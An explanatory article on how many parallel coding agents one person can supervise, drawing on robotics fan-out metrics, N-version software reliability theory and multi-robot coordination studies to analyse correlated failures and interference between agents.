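# Correlated failures and interference among parallel language-model agents

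## What fan-out measures and where it assumes independence

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools for reading, editing and testing code. The software that gives the model its tools, files and instructions is called a harness. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two examples. One person, the supervisor, can start several agents at once, assign their work, answer their questions and check their results. How many agents the supervisor can keep going depends on how much attention each one needs, and robotics researchers developed a formula for this number about twenty years ago. Coding agents often share a model, a set of instructions and a codebase, so several can fail for the same reason (correlated failure), and one can damage another's work (interference). The formula leaves out both problems, which also affect how many agents one person can supervise.

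*ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a developer with three Claude Code sessions open, one building a frontend feature, one fixing a backend bug and one writing tests. When the bug-fixing session asks for clarification, the developer answers while the other two continue. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 people in their own research organisation who regularly work like this. Eight usually ran three sessions, and most ran between two and four, though one had given small, separate issues to 20 cloud sessions. The researchers had invited people with long experience of running more than two sessions, so these figures describe enthusiasts rather than programmers in general.

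A repository stores a software project's files and their history. A branch is a separate line of changes within the repository, and merging combines one branch with another. Developers usually propose a merge by submitting the changes for review in a pull request. A repository ordinarily has one working directory, the folder where people and agents edit files, with one branch open at a time. Agents that share this folder overwrite each other's changes, as Keck-Warren (2026) explains in *How to run multiple AI agents in parallel with git worktrees*. Worktrees, a feature of the version-control program Git, give each agent its own folder and branch but keep a shared history. Anthropic describes the same arrangement for Claude Code. Combining the agents' work still requires merging their branches.

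### Neglect time, interaction time and their ratio

In robotics, fan-out is the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once. *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) derives it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to bring its performance back up.

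For a coding agent, neglect time ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or hits an error it cannot get past. It can also end without a signal, when the agent chooses a wrong design and keeps writing code. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, draw the same distinction for drones. An engine failure ends neglect time at a definite moment, while a navigation system may degrade slowly until performance crosses the threshold.

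Interaction time includes more than typing a reply. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), divide it into four parts: looking over all the robots and choosing one, recalling that robot's situation, working out what to do, and giving the command. Recalling the situation can take a while with coding agents. One developer told Long and colleagues that, on returning to a session, they couldn't remember or even find the original request.

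Suppose an agent runs for 54 minutes and then needs 6 minutes of attention. The whole cycle lasts 60 minutes and takes up 6 of the supervisor's, or a tenth. Olsen and Goodrich name this share "robot attention demand" and define fan-out (FO) as its inverse. With NT for neglect time and IT for interaction time:

FO = (NT + IT) / IT = (54 + 6) / 6 = 10

In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) write fan-out as NT / IT + 1, where NT is neglect time and IT is interaction time. If one agent can run alone for 54 minutes and each of the others needs 6 minutes of attention, the supervisor can serve nine others while the first runs. The "plus one" counts the agent that is running. The paper's own version replaces IT with "interaction effort", because nobody can observe exactly when a user is thinking about a particular robot.

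To handle 10 agents, the supervisor has to work without a break, serving the first agent from minute 0 to minute 6, the second from 6 to 12, and so on until the tenth is finished at minute 60, exactly when the first stops again. An eleventh agent would leave every agent idle for 6 minutes in each round. Cummings and Mitchell therefore treat the ratio as an ideal upper bound. They also cite several studies in which operators who were busy more than 70% of the time performed significantly worse. In this example, seven agents already take up 42 minutes of every hour, or 70%.

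Coding tasks are rarely all alike, and Crandall and colleagues also give a test for mixed teams, which requires each robot's neglect time to be long enough for the person to serve all the others. A team fails this test if one agent stops every 12 minutes and three others need 6 minutes of attention each, because serving those three takes 18 minutes, however long they can run alone.

### Activity time

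Olsen and Wood put a different quantity in the numerator. Activity time (AT) runs from a user's command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command. A user who does not trust a robot's odometer may watch it all the way to its goal, and those minutes count as activity but not as neglect. The two times are related by the overlap O, the fraction of the interaction time during which the robot keeps working:

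AT = O × IT + NT, and FO = AT / IT

If the agent in the example halts whenever the supervisor attends to it, O is 0, activity time is 54 minutes and fan-out is 9. If it keeps working, O is 1, activity time is 60 minutes and fan-out is 10. The team has ten agents in both cases, but Olsen and Wood count only the agents at work, and in the first case one is always halted while the supervisor attends to it.

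They changed the quantity because neglect time was hard to measure. At first they placed a simulated robot at a random spot, gave it a random goal and timed it until it arrived or got stuck. The times were consistently too long because real users stepped in early when they saw a dead end coming, or set short goals when they doubted the robot could manage longer ones. A developer who checks on an agent after 20 minutes, worried about what it might be doing, shortens its neglect time in the same way. The 54-minute figure therefore depends on the supervisor's trust as well as the agent's ability.

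To test the equation, Olsen and Wood had eight people race through simulated mazes, each with 18 robots available. The three types of robot all had the same controls. If the controls determine the interaction time, activity time divided by fan-out should be the same for all three. Mean fan-out rose from 1.46 for the simplest robots to 5.11 for the most sophisticated, while the interaction effort computed this way was 3.06, 2.77 and 2.88, with no statistically significant difference. In a later test, they slowed one type of robot down so that each person could keep more of them moving, and the effort per robot rose from about 2.5 to 3.5. Olsen and Wood attribute the rise to the extra monitoring and switching. So interaction time depends somewhat on the number of robots, even when the robots don't affect one another.

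### What kind of independence the formula needs

Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, explicitly assume that the robots perform independent tasks. Their diagram of one person with two robots includes a link between the robots, but they note that this link "has no effect on the behavior of the team" when the tasks are independent. Cummings and Mitchell likewise present the ratio as a bound for vehicles of the same kind doing independent tasks.

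In a footnote, Crandall and colleagues define robots as independent if one cannot do another's job and if the performance of one does not depend on the performance of another. This definition rules out interference but, at least on a literal reading, allows correlated failure. For example, two robots with batteries from the same bad batch may fail on the same afternoon even though neither affects the other.

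The ratio doesn't require this second, statistical kind of independence, because it contains only averages. Ten agents that each need a tenth of the supervisor's time need all of it, whether their stops are spread over the hour or bunched together. So as long as each agent's average times stay the same, correlated failures leave the calculated fan-out at 10 but affect how long stopped agents wait for the supervisor.

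Cummings and Mitchell made room for waiting by adding a wait time (WT) to the denominator:

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

An average wait of 3 minutes would lower the fan-out in the example from 10 to 7. In their simulation, where 12 participants each supervised four drones, including waiting time cut the predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the decision aids on the screen. The drones were independent by design. Most of the waiting occurred because operators failed to notice that a drone needed them, and queues contributed much less. The developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed had the same trouble and would discover that an agent had been waiting for an answer to a question. Some waiting comes with any team of agents, so a long wait is not by itself evidence that the agents failed together.

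Interference alters the ratio itself. If agents get in each other's way, neglect time and interaction time depend on N, the number of agents, and a team of N is feasible only when

N ≤ NT(N) / IT(N) + 1

If ten agents work in one codebase, each might get stuck after 42 minutes instead of 54 because of the others' edits, and the supervisor might need 7 minutes instead of 6 to sort it out. The ratio would then drop to 7 from the 10 measured with a single agent, so ten agents would be too many. With seven agents there would presumably be fewer collisions, so the workable number would be somewhere from seven to nine. Olsen and Goodrich mention that crowded robots can also run into each other, but they class this as a limit of the task, separate from the limit on the user's attention.

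A change in neglect time does not necessarily indicate interference, however. Crandall and Cummings had 12 people collect objects from a simulated maze with two, four, six or eight robots. Neglect time rose steeply with team size, although the tasks were supposed to be independent. People with two robots attended to them often, which cut the neglect periods short, while people with eight left them alone for longer and sent them deeper into the maze. As a result, the fan-out calculated from NT / IT + 1 rose almost linearly with the number of robots in the session where the times were measured. The teams that performed best had between four and six robots, and none of the four prediction methods they compared gave that answer consistently. A developer who times one closely watched agent and puts the result into the formula could easily get a fan-out that is too low because close attention shortened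 the neglect time, or too high because the measurement left out interference between agents.

### Correlated failure and interference in software

Claude Code sessions in a project read the same instruction file, CLAUDE.md, which Anthropic lists as a prerequisite for parallel work. If this file gave an outdated command for running the tests, three agents working on unrelated tickets in separate worktrees would all get stuck at the same step. This would be a correlated failure with the file as its common cause. No agent would have touched another's work, and all three would still get stuck if they ran one after another.

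Long and colleagues illustrate interference with two tickets in a support portal, one to fix the pagination of a list and one to add an export function. Both require edits to `tickets.py`. An agent could complete either ticket alone, but two agents working at the same time risk conflicting edits, so Long and colleagues' planning tool recommends doing the tickets in sequence. One of their interviewees found that reconciling overlapping work in one repository took longer than doing the tasks in order would have.

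*Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) points out that agents with separate worktrees for their files still share network ports, databases and outside services unless someone separates those too. If one agent resets a test database while another is running its tests, the second agent sees failures that have nothing to do with its own code. The supervisor may mistake these for an ordinary bug. A failure is due to interference, rather than a common cause, if the agent would not have failed working alone.

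### Different tasks and repeated tasks

Fan-out has another meaning in writing about agent software. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) uses it to mean assigning one task, or parts of it, to several workers and then selecting or combining their outputs. The robotics sense, how many agents a person can handle, is the one that matters for a supervisor's capacity. But the software sense highlights that people run many agents for two quite different purposes.

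One purpose of fan-out is throughput. Each agent gets a different task, and the supervisor wants all of them done. Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel*, for example, suggests handing off independent tasks and checking back later. The other purpose is reliability. Several agents get the same task, and the supervisor compares the candidates or looks for agreement among them. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* describes sending one specification to several agents and choosing among the implementations. Cross-checking is also meant to improve reliability, without repeating the whole task. A developer in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) has models from different providers audit each other's work, reasoning that each has "its own biases and blindspots".

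Correlated failures matter more when agents vote on one task than when they work on different tasks. If three agents each succeed 80% of the time, a supervisor that gives them three different tasks can expect 2.4 finished tasks on average, whether or not the agents tend to fail together. If all three instead attempt the same task, the majority decides, and failed agents agree on the wrong answer, then independent agents would be right 89.6% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). Agents that always fail together would be right only 80% of the time, the same as a single agent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* gives an example in which three workers repeat the same shallow diagnosis and only one identifies the real fault, a race condition (a bug that depends on the order in which events happen), so a majority vote would pick the wrong answer.

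Interference follows nearly the opposite pattern. Candidates for the same task are alternatives, so the supervisor can keep one and discard the rest, with nothing to reconcile as long as each agent had its own environment. But changes from different tasks must all live in the same codebase, so they can conflict.

Evidence about one use therefore may not apply to the other. An experiment that gives many models the same problems and counts their shared mistakes is directly relevant to repeated tasks. But some of those mistakes are shared because the problems are hard for every model, and agents on different tickets do not face the same problem. The findings apply to those agents only where their mistakes still have a common cause, such as misreading the same library. Conversely, a provider outage that halts five agents on five tickets seriously disrupts the supervisor's work, but it is not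 evidence of whether those agents would make the same error on one ticket.

Some arrangements, such as Claude Code's `/batch` command, fall in between. The command splits one large change among 5 to 30 agents, each of which works in its own worktree and opens its own pull request. The agents do different tasks, but the tasks all come from one plan, and every agent is a Claude session. A mistake in the plan can affect all the tasks, and the pull requests still have to fit together.

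## How correlated failures change one supervisor's load

Two agents can fail together without exchanging a message or touching the same file. The explanation comes from 1980s research on safety-critical software. Engineers hoped to make such software more reliable through N-version programming, in which separate teams each write a program to the same specification and the system uses the majority output. If two programs each fail on one input in 1,000, and their failures are independent, they fail together on one in a million. According to *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), early practitioners seem to have assumed that teams who didn't talk to each other would write programs that failed independently.

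### Why separately written programs fail on the same inputs

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that this doesn't follow. They imagine a large population of programmers and define θ(x) as the proportion who would write a program that fails on input x. Later writers call θ(x) the difficulty of the input. For any one input, two separately written programs do fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². But nobody knows which input will come next, so what matters is the average of θ(x)² over all inputs:

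P(both fail) = (mean difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

Independence would give only the first term. The variance is never negative, so the pair can do no better than that.

Suppose a program has a 2% chance of failing on easy inputs, which make up 90% of the total, and an 82% chance of failing on hard inputs, which make up the other 10%. A single program then fails on 10% of inputs (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.82). If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 1% of inputs, but here they both fail on 6.8% (0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82²). When the first program fails, the input is probably hard, since 82% of failures happen on hard inputs, so the second program also fails 68% of the time.

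Failures are independent only if every input is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee consider unlikely in most applications. Making programs more reliable doesn't make their failures independent. Littlewood and colleagues give an example in which every program correctly handles the input that makes up 99% of the demand. A randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time. Two randomly chosen programs fail together 0.37% of the time, about 110 times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

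The same reasoning applies to a supervisor who gives one ticket to two agents and hopes that at least one gets it right. Unlike a program, which always does the same thing with the same input, an agent may pass a ticket on one run and fail it on the next, so θ(x) can stand for the probability that a run fails on ticket x. Both agents are more likely to fail if the ticket is vague or depends on an obscure library.

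Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs written with different methods, such as different programming languages or testing regimes. Each method has its own difficulty for each input, and a covariance replaces the variance:

P(both fail) = (mean difficulty for A) × (mean difficulty for B) + covariance of the two difficulties

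The covariance is negative if the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. Suppose method A has the failure rates in the example above, and method B has the same rates but a different tenth of the inputs is hard for it. A program using method A and a program using method B would both fail on only 0.36% of inputs, compared with 1% if their failures were independent.

Littlewood and colleagues suspect that this possibility is "little more than an interesting mathematical curiosity", because nobody could currently justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. They are more confident in a modest version of the result. They expect two methods with different difficulties to produce fewer joint failures than one method used twice, all else being equal, even if the covariance is positive. This advantage may disappear if one method is much less reliable than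 the other. If method B failed on 70% of inputs of every kind, its failures would be uncorrelated with A's, but the mixed pair would still fail together on 7% of inputs, slightly more than two programs written with method A.

### Agents on different tasks

Eckhardt and Lee's result is about programs that receive the same input. A supervisor who wants throughput gives each agent a different ticket, and this removes the link. Suppose two tickets come separately from a mix that is 10% hard and 90% easy, with the same failure rates as before. Both are hard 1% of the time, exactly one is hard 18% of the time, and both are easy 81% of the time. The chance that both agents fail is therefore

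0.01 × 0.82² + 0.18 × 0.82 × 0.02 + 0.81 × 0.02² = 0.01

or 1%, just as under independence. One agent's failure suggests that its own ticket was hard, but provides no information about the other ticket.

Agents on different tasks need a common cause to fail together. It could be shared instructions, such as the outdated test command in CLAUDE.md, or a shared tool, such as a package server that goes down. It could also be a batch of similar tasks. If 20 tickets each move one module to the new version of a library, and the library's documentation is wrong, all 20 are likely to be hard. Eckhardt and Lee's formula then applies again, with the batch in place of the input.

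*The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) describes Hughes's hardware model, which has the same structure. An emergency cooling system has two similar pumps and needs one of them to start. Under any given conditions the pumps fail independently, but some conditions are more stressful than others. If one pump fails, the conditions are probably stressful, so the other is more likely to fail. For coding agents, the conditions would include the network, the package servers and the instruction files.

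A shared model has a weaker effect. Littlewood also considers one component that works in two separately chosen environments. If nobody knows how good the component is, a first failure suggests that it is weak and makes a second failure more likely. Suppose a new model release has a failure rate of either 5% or 15% on tickets, with equal probability. Two agents that use it on unrelated tickets would both fail with probability 1.25%, compared with 1% if the rate were known to be 10%. This dependence comes from the supervisor's uncertainty about the model, so once the supervisor knows the true rate, a failure on one ticket no longer changes the forecast for an unrelated one.

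### Ten agents and one shared event

An example with invented numbers shows how a common cause affects the supervisor's hourly load. Ten agents work on separate tasks. Each has a 10% chance per hour of stopping and needing unplanned help, which takes the supervisor 6 minutes. In one version, the agents stop independently. In the other, there is a 2% chance each hour of an event that stops all ten. If the event doesn't happen, each agent stops on its own with a probability of about 8.2%, so its overall chance of stopping is still 10%.

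| | Independent stops | With a shared event |
|---|---|---|
| Mean calls for help per hour | 1 | 1 |
| Variance of the number of calls | 0.90 | 2.39 |
| Hours with no calls | 35% | 42% |
| Hours with more than three calls | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| Hours with ten calls | 1 in 10 billion | 2% |

The correlation between any two agents' stops is only 0.18. The shared event happens about once in 50 working hours, and between these events the supervisor has more quiet hours than with independent agents. Someone who tried this team for a few days could easily conclude that ten agents were no trouble to supervise.

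When all ten agents stop at once, the supervisor helps the first immediately, the second waits 6 minutes, and the tenth waits 54. The average wait is 27 minutes. In total the agents lose 330 minutes, 270 waiting and 60 getting help. Averaged over all hours, the loss is 6.6 of the 600 agent-minutes available per hour, or about 1%. A supervisor who cares only about average output might reasonably accept the risk. But if every agent must get an answer within 15 minutes, the supervisor can manage only two agents when they all stop at once, because a third would get its answer after 18 minutes.

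Reliability engineers often summarise common causes with a "beta factor", the probability that when one component fails, the others have also failed from a common cause. In the example it is 20%, because 2 of the 10 percentage points come from the shared event. Littlewood cites a 1981 study of redundant hardware with some data for factors between 7% and 40%. The example falls inside that range, though hardware is weak evidence about coding agents.

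Littlewood also questions whether the factor stays the same as components improve. Suppose better agents stop on their own half as often, but the shared event is just as likely as before. Mean calls fall from 1 to 0.6 an hour, but the chance of ten simultaneous calls stays at 2%, and the shared event now causes a third of each agent's stops. If the supervisor responds to the improvement by running 20 agents, the last one in the queue will wait 114 minutes when the shared event occurs.

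### When one fix serves every agent

A common cause can also save the supervisor work. Suppose the supervisor sees immediately that all ten agents have stopped for the same reason and sends them all one fix, which takes 6 minutes. Individual stops still produce 0.8 calls an hour on average, but the shared event adds 0.02 fixes an hour instead of 0.2. The supervisor then spends an average of 6 × 0.82, or about 4.9, minutes an hour on fixes, compared with 6 minutes for independent agents. The waiting also almost disappears, since all ten agents are back at work after 6 minutes.

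The event takes 6 minutes if the supervisor can diagnose the problem once and send the fix to all ten agents together, and 60 if each agent needs its own diagnosis and fix. Cummings and Mitchell divide the operator's part of an interaction into identifying the problem, solving it and communicating the solution. When the failures share a cause, the supervisor needs to do the first two steps only once, but may have to repeat the third for each agent. If the first two steps take 5 minutes and instructing each agent takes 1 minute, the event takes 15 minutes.

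Diagnosis can be difficult because one cause may produce different symptoms. When a package server breaks, one agent might report a failed installation, another a missing module and a third a test timeout. The number of agents that stop within an hour is a useful clue. In the example, the shared event is involved in about a third of the hours in which at least three agents stop, and about three quarters of those in which at least four stop. By the fourth stop, the supervisor should probably look for a common cause before repairing anything else.

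Looking for a shared cause can be worthwhile even if the diagnosis is slow. Ten separate repairs take an hour of the supervisor's time and leave agents idle for an average of 33 minutes. Finding and fixing a shared cause in half an hour would save the supervisor 30 minutes and reduce the average idle time to 30 minutes. If the stops turn out to be unrelated, however, the search only delays the individual repairs.

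Sending a fix to every agent is easiest when the fault is outside their work. The supervisor can correct a wrong command in a shared instruction file once, then tell the agents to read the file again. After a provider outage, the supervisor may only need to restart the agents. An ambiguous specification is harder to fix because, although the supervisor can send everyone the same clarification, each agent may already have written code based on its own interpretation. The supervisor then has up to ten different sets of changes to check and undo, and each may take longer than 6 minutes.

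### Waiting time in the fan-out ratio

Cummings and Mitchell add wait time to the denominator of the fan-out formula. This consists of the time a vehicle spends in the queue while the operator helps another, and the time lost because the operator hasn't noticed a problem. In their drone simulation, queue waits averaged 35 seconds and delays from unnoticed problems averaged 264 seconds. But for one group of participants, queue times rose sharply in the busier sessions. Most of that waiting came from a few large queues late in those sessions, when several difficult changes of plan were due.

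In the example with ten agents, each agent needs unplanned help about once every 600 minutes. If agents never wait for help, the fan-out is 600 / 6 + 1 = 101. One stop in five comes from the shared event, with an average wait of 27 minutes, so the average wait over all stops is 5.4 minutes, ignoring the short queues that form by chance. Including this wait reduces the fan-out to about 54. But if 54 agents all stopped at once, they would wait much longer than ten would. When the waiting time is recalculated for each team size, the largest team the formula allows is 28 agents.

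Cummings and Mitchell intend the result as a more conservative upper bound on how many vehicles a person can control, not as a prediction. With 28 agents, the supervisor would spend only about 17 minutes an hour on unplanned help on average. The formula gives such a low number partly because it counts some of the supervisor's time more than once. In their example of two robots, the second waits in the queue while the operator helps the first, and the denominator counts that time twice. If ten agents queue together, the overlap is much larger. The lower figure is a useful warning about idle agents, but it exaggerates how busy the supervisor is.

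Nickerson and Skiena (2005), in *Attention and Communication*, studied a case in which an operator knows in advance where robots will need help. Their semi-autonomous cars drive themselves except in difficult places, such as traffic circles, where the operator must take over. They cite a test of remote driving in which an intervention took 161 seconds on average. At that rate, if four cars need help at the same time, the last one goes unmonitored for over 8 minutes.

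Nickerson and Skiena also simulated routes on which the operator had to drive each car 30% of the way, never controlling two cars at once. The standard formula gives a fan-out of 3.3. They measured an "effective fan-out", which is how many times faster the whole group arrives than if the cars went one after another. It was 2.8 when the cars took different random routes and 2.3 when they all took the same one. The share of the route that required attention was the same in both cases, but the demanding stretches of different routes were easier to fit around each other.

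Ten agents that start similar tasks together may all finish, and need review, at about the same time. The supervisor can avoid this by staggering the starts, much as Nickerson and Skiena space out their cars. Staggering doesn't help with an outage, which stops every agent at once. Nickerson and Skiena compare such emergencies to a surge of calls at a call centre, where a backup centre elsewhere can take some of the load, but a supervisor working alone has no backup.

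### The effective number of agents

Researchers often express correlation as an effective number:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of sources and ρ is the average correlation between the errors of any two. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth as much as a smaller number of independent ones.

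The formula comes from the variance of an average. If n independent estimates each have variance σ², their average has variance σ² / n. If every pair of estimates has correlation ρ, this variance is multiplied by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. The effective number is how many independent estimates would give an equally precise average. It approaches 1 / ρ as n increases, so with a correlation of 0.2, the average of a thousand estimates is less precise than the average of five independent ones.

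Researchers often use the formula when they combine verdicts from several language models judging the same answer. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges with an average error correlation of 0.206 had an effective number of 3.51. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports an effective number of about 2.6 for 21 judge configurations with a correlation of 0.36. That panel still did better than any of its individual judges, so voting can help even when the effective number is low.

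The same calculation can help a supervisor who gives one task to several agents and takes a majority vote, but it leaves out how the chance of a shared error varies with the input. For this reason, Eckhardt and Lee doubted in 1985 that one correlation coefficient could capture shared errors. With the easy and hard inputs from the earlier example, one program fails 10% of the time. In a vote among three programs, most are wrong on 9.3% of inputs, and among five programs, on 9.6%. If the programs failed independently, these figures would be 2.8% and 0.9%. Extra votes reduce errors on the easy inputs, where there was little to gain, but increase them on the hard ones, where most programs are wrong. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports real cases in which all nine models gave the wrong answer. This happened on 5.1% of the items, and no way of counting the votes could have corrected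 them.

For agents on different tasks, the effective number does not measure throughput. The ten agents in the common-cause example have a correlation of 0.18 and so an effective number of 3.8, but they don't do the work of 3.8 agents, because they have ten separate tasks and nobody averages the results. On average, nine of the ten need no unplanned help in a given hour, whether or not their stops are correlated. The formula's denominator, about 2.65, is the ratio between the two variances in the table, 2.39 and 0.90, and it measures how much more unevenly calls for help arrive when stops are correlated.

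## How interference grows with the number of agents

Interference increases the average attention each agent needs, while correlated failures do not. The extra work can grow faster than the number of agents because it depends on the number of pairs. A team of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so two agents form 1 pair, five form 10 and ten form 45.

Take the agents from the fan-out example, which run for 54 minutes and then need 6 minutes of attention. Suppose that in each 60-minute cycle any two of them clash with probability q, perhaps by changing the same function in incompatible ways. If the supervisor needs m minutes to sort out a clash, a team of n agents is manageable only when

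6n + q × m × n(n − 1)/2 ≤ 60

Let m be 10 minutes. If 5% of pairs clash in each cycle, seven agents take up 52.5 minutes on average and eight take up 62, so the limit falls from ten agents to seven. If 20% of pairs clash, the limit falls to five. The formula is an illustration with invented numbers, not a result from the robotics literature.

Without clashes, every extra agent costs the supervisor 6 minutes. When 20% of pairs clash, the second agent costs 8 minutes and the sixth costs 16, because the sixth can clash with any of the other five. This makes improvements to the agents less useful. Suppose each agent needed only 3 minutes of attention in a 60-minute cycle:

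| Pairs that clash in a cycle | Most agents, at 6 minutes each | Most agents, at 3 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 20 |
| 5% | 7 | 10 |
| 20% | 5 | 6 |

Longer runs may not help either. If each agent ran for 114 minutes and then needed 6 minutes of a person's attention, one person could supervise 20 independent agents. But each agent would make about twice as many edits before stopping, so there would be about four times as many pairs of edits that might clash. A 20% chance of a clash would become about 59% (1 − 0.8⁴), and the limit would still be five agents.

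These limits are averages. With seven agents and a 5% chance of a clash between any two of them, about 28% of cycles would have two or more clashes, and the work in those cycles would not fit into the hour.

The formula also assumes that every pair is equally likely to clash, which is no longer true if a supervisor divides up the codebase. If eight agents work in four separate modules, two to a module, only 4 of the 28 pairs can clash. Even at 20%, the supervisor could then manage all eight. Of the 14 developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed, 11 split up code or tasks so that agents wouldn't touch each other's work. Two more kept their agents in entirely separate projects, and one accepted the overlap and resolved the conflicts later.

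The formula also assumes that every clash reaches the supervisor. If the agents could settle half of the clashes themselves, the 20% would become 10% and the limit would rise from five to six. The formula leaves out clashes among three or more agents, so it may overestimate the limit where one agent changes a function that all the others use.

### Constant, linear and faster-than-linear effort

In *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams*, Sycara and Lewis classify tasks by how the operator's effort grows with the number of robots. They borrow their notation from computer science, where O(n) describes an algorithm whose running time grows in proportion to n, the size of its input.

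The operator's effort is constant, or O(1), when one command serves any number of robots. An operator might draw a region on a map and let the robots divide the search among themselves. Effort is proportional to the number of robots, or O(n), when the robots work independently and the operator deals with each in turn, for example to approve a target. The fan-out formula describes the O(n) case.

An operator's effort grows faster than the number of robots when the robots depend on each other. Sycara and Lewis write this as O(>n) and give the example of two robots pushing a box. When one robot pushes a corner, the box turns, so the operator has to make the other robot push the opposite corner. Then the first robot needs attention again. Sycara and Lewis call these "cascading demands".

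The formula for pairs is one example of O(>n) effort, because the extra work grows roughly with the square of the team's size. Sycara and Lewis say only that dependent tasks could require arbitrarily large effort, and don't specify a growth curve. Their graph of the three classes shows a hypothesis rather than measurements.

A software project can involve all three kinds of effort. A supervisor can correct a shared instruction file once for all the agents, but has to answer each agent's questions separately. If two agents have designed incompatible interfaces, correcting one interface may require changing the other.

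Automation can move a task from one class to another. For example, robots that coordinate their own pushing would need only a destination from the operator. However, Sycara and Lewis point out that designers fix much of a swarm's behaviour in advance, which makes it hard for an operator to redirect the robots later.

### Experiments with coupled robots

Sycara and Lewis consider O(>n) control, where the operator's workload grows faster than the number of robots, extremely difficult even with a few robots. They cite a box-pushing experiment, *Assessing coordination overhead in control of robot teams* (2007). Fourteen people who had never controlled robots used two simulated robots to push a box along a hallway. Each person had three eight-minute sessions. In one, they drove two identical robots by hand. In another, they could also set waypoints, map locations that a robot drives to by itself.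 In the remaining session, they could also set waypoints, but one of the robots was a less capable model.

The researchers wanted to separate the work of coordinating robots from the work of controlling each one, so they defined a robot's coordination demand (CD):

CD = time spent on other robots to keep them in step with this one / this robot's neglect time

If an agent has 54 minutes of neglect time and its supervisor spends 27 of them making other agents' work fit with that agent's, its coordination demand is 0.5 and the other 27 minutes are free. The researchers measured people's free time by giving them a simple matching task to do whenever they could.

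No operator did any of the matching task while driving the robots by hand, and coordination demand was 1, the maximum. With waypoints, operators had some free time because both robots could move at once. As the researchers had expected, two different robots took significantly more of the operator's time than two identical ones, because uneven pushes turn the box more often.

So two robots that depend on each other can fully occupy one person. But the robots depended on each other in every session, and a manually driven robot stops when the operator turns away, even if it is working alone. The maximum score may therefore be due as much to manual driving as to the box. With two robots there is also only one pair, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly the effort grows as the team gets larger.

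*Assessing cooperation in human control of heterogeneous robots* (Wang, Wang and Lewis, 2008) extended the measure to teams with different types of robot. Nineteen people each controlled six simulated robots in a damaged building. Three "explorers" had laser scanners for mapping but no cameras, and three "inspectors" had only cameras. To record a victim's position, an inspector had to find the victim in an area an explorer had already mapped.

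People explored more of the building and found more victims when the scanners had a range of 20 metres than when a 5-metre range forced the robots to stay close together. In another condition, the range was 5 metres but each explorer automatically followed an inspector. This greatly reduced the inspectors' coordination demand and the total time people spent controlling robots. People also found somewhat more victims than when they coordinated the short-range robots themselves, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

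Coordination demand did not reliably predict performance. For the explorers, it was higher with the long-range scanners, although people did better with them, because the larger map gave the inspectors more to search. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, it also didn't correlate with the number of victims found. One participant's coordination demand was only 0.185 for the explorers and 0.06 for the inspectors, partly because the participant ignored some of the robots. Similarly, a developer who forgets about two agents will spend little time coordinating them.

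Robots can also coordinate by keeping out of each other's way. In *Mixed-initiative multirobot control in USAR* (urban search and rescue), Wang and Lewis (2007) had 14 people search for victims with three simulated robots. In one condition, people planned all the routes. In the other, the robots planned their own routes, avoiding areas that another robot planned to search, and people could intervene. The robots explored more of the building when they planned their own routes, and people found slightly more victims (p = 0.088). Without an operator, the robots explored about as much but found fewer victims.

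Wang, Lewis and Chien (2010), in *Teams Organization and Performance Analysis in Autonomous Human-Robot Teams*, got a similar result with 30 pairs of people, each pair sharing 24 robots. Pairs whose robots planned their own routes found 15.9 victims on average, compared with 12.3 for pairs who planned the routes themselves. With manual planning, an average of more than four robots never received a route. In an earlier experiment, people were at or beyond their limits with 12 robots each. When they no longer had to navigate, they found twice as many victims and reported a much lower workload.

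Both experiments suggest that a person can handle more robots if the robots keep their own plans from conflicting. But automatic planning also saved people the work of navigating each robot. Neither experiment included robots that planned their own routes and ignored one another, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from less interference.

### One stuck robot, several calls for help

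A queue of help requests works well for independent robots, because the operator can fix one while the others keep working. Kaminka and Elmaliach, in *Towards Single-Operator Control of Tightly-Coordinated Robot Teams*, argue that it works badly for coordinated ones. If one robot gets stuck, the robots that depend on it soon call for help too and sit idle until the operator fixes the problem. The operator must also watch how the robots are working together, which is hard to judge from separate reports. For example, three robots may all be moving normally while they drift out of formation.

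Kaminka and Elmaliach argued this but didn't count calls for help to test it. Their experiments, which used Sony's AIBO robot dogs, tested ways to reduce the problem. In one, operators steering the leader of a three-robot formation had fewer failures when a display showed the robots' relative positions than when they had only the camera views.

In another experiment, the researchers disabled one of the three robots and timed how long eight operators took to find it. Each operator could switch between driving the two working robots, or drive one while the other searched by itself. Letting one robot search by itself was faster for two of the disabled robot's three test positions and slightly slower for the third, which was far from its usual place.

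Coding agents can depend on each other in a similar way. Suppose one agent is designing a data format and three others are writing code that uses it. If the first agent gets stuck, the supervisor may soon have four stopped agents. As with a common cause, one fix may get all four going again, but here the supervisor has to find the agent that is holding up the others. If the supervisor gets to that agent last and gives each of the other three 6 minutes, that is 18 minutes spent on agents that still can't finish.

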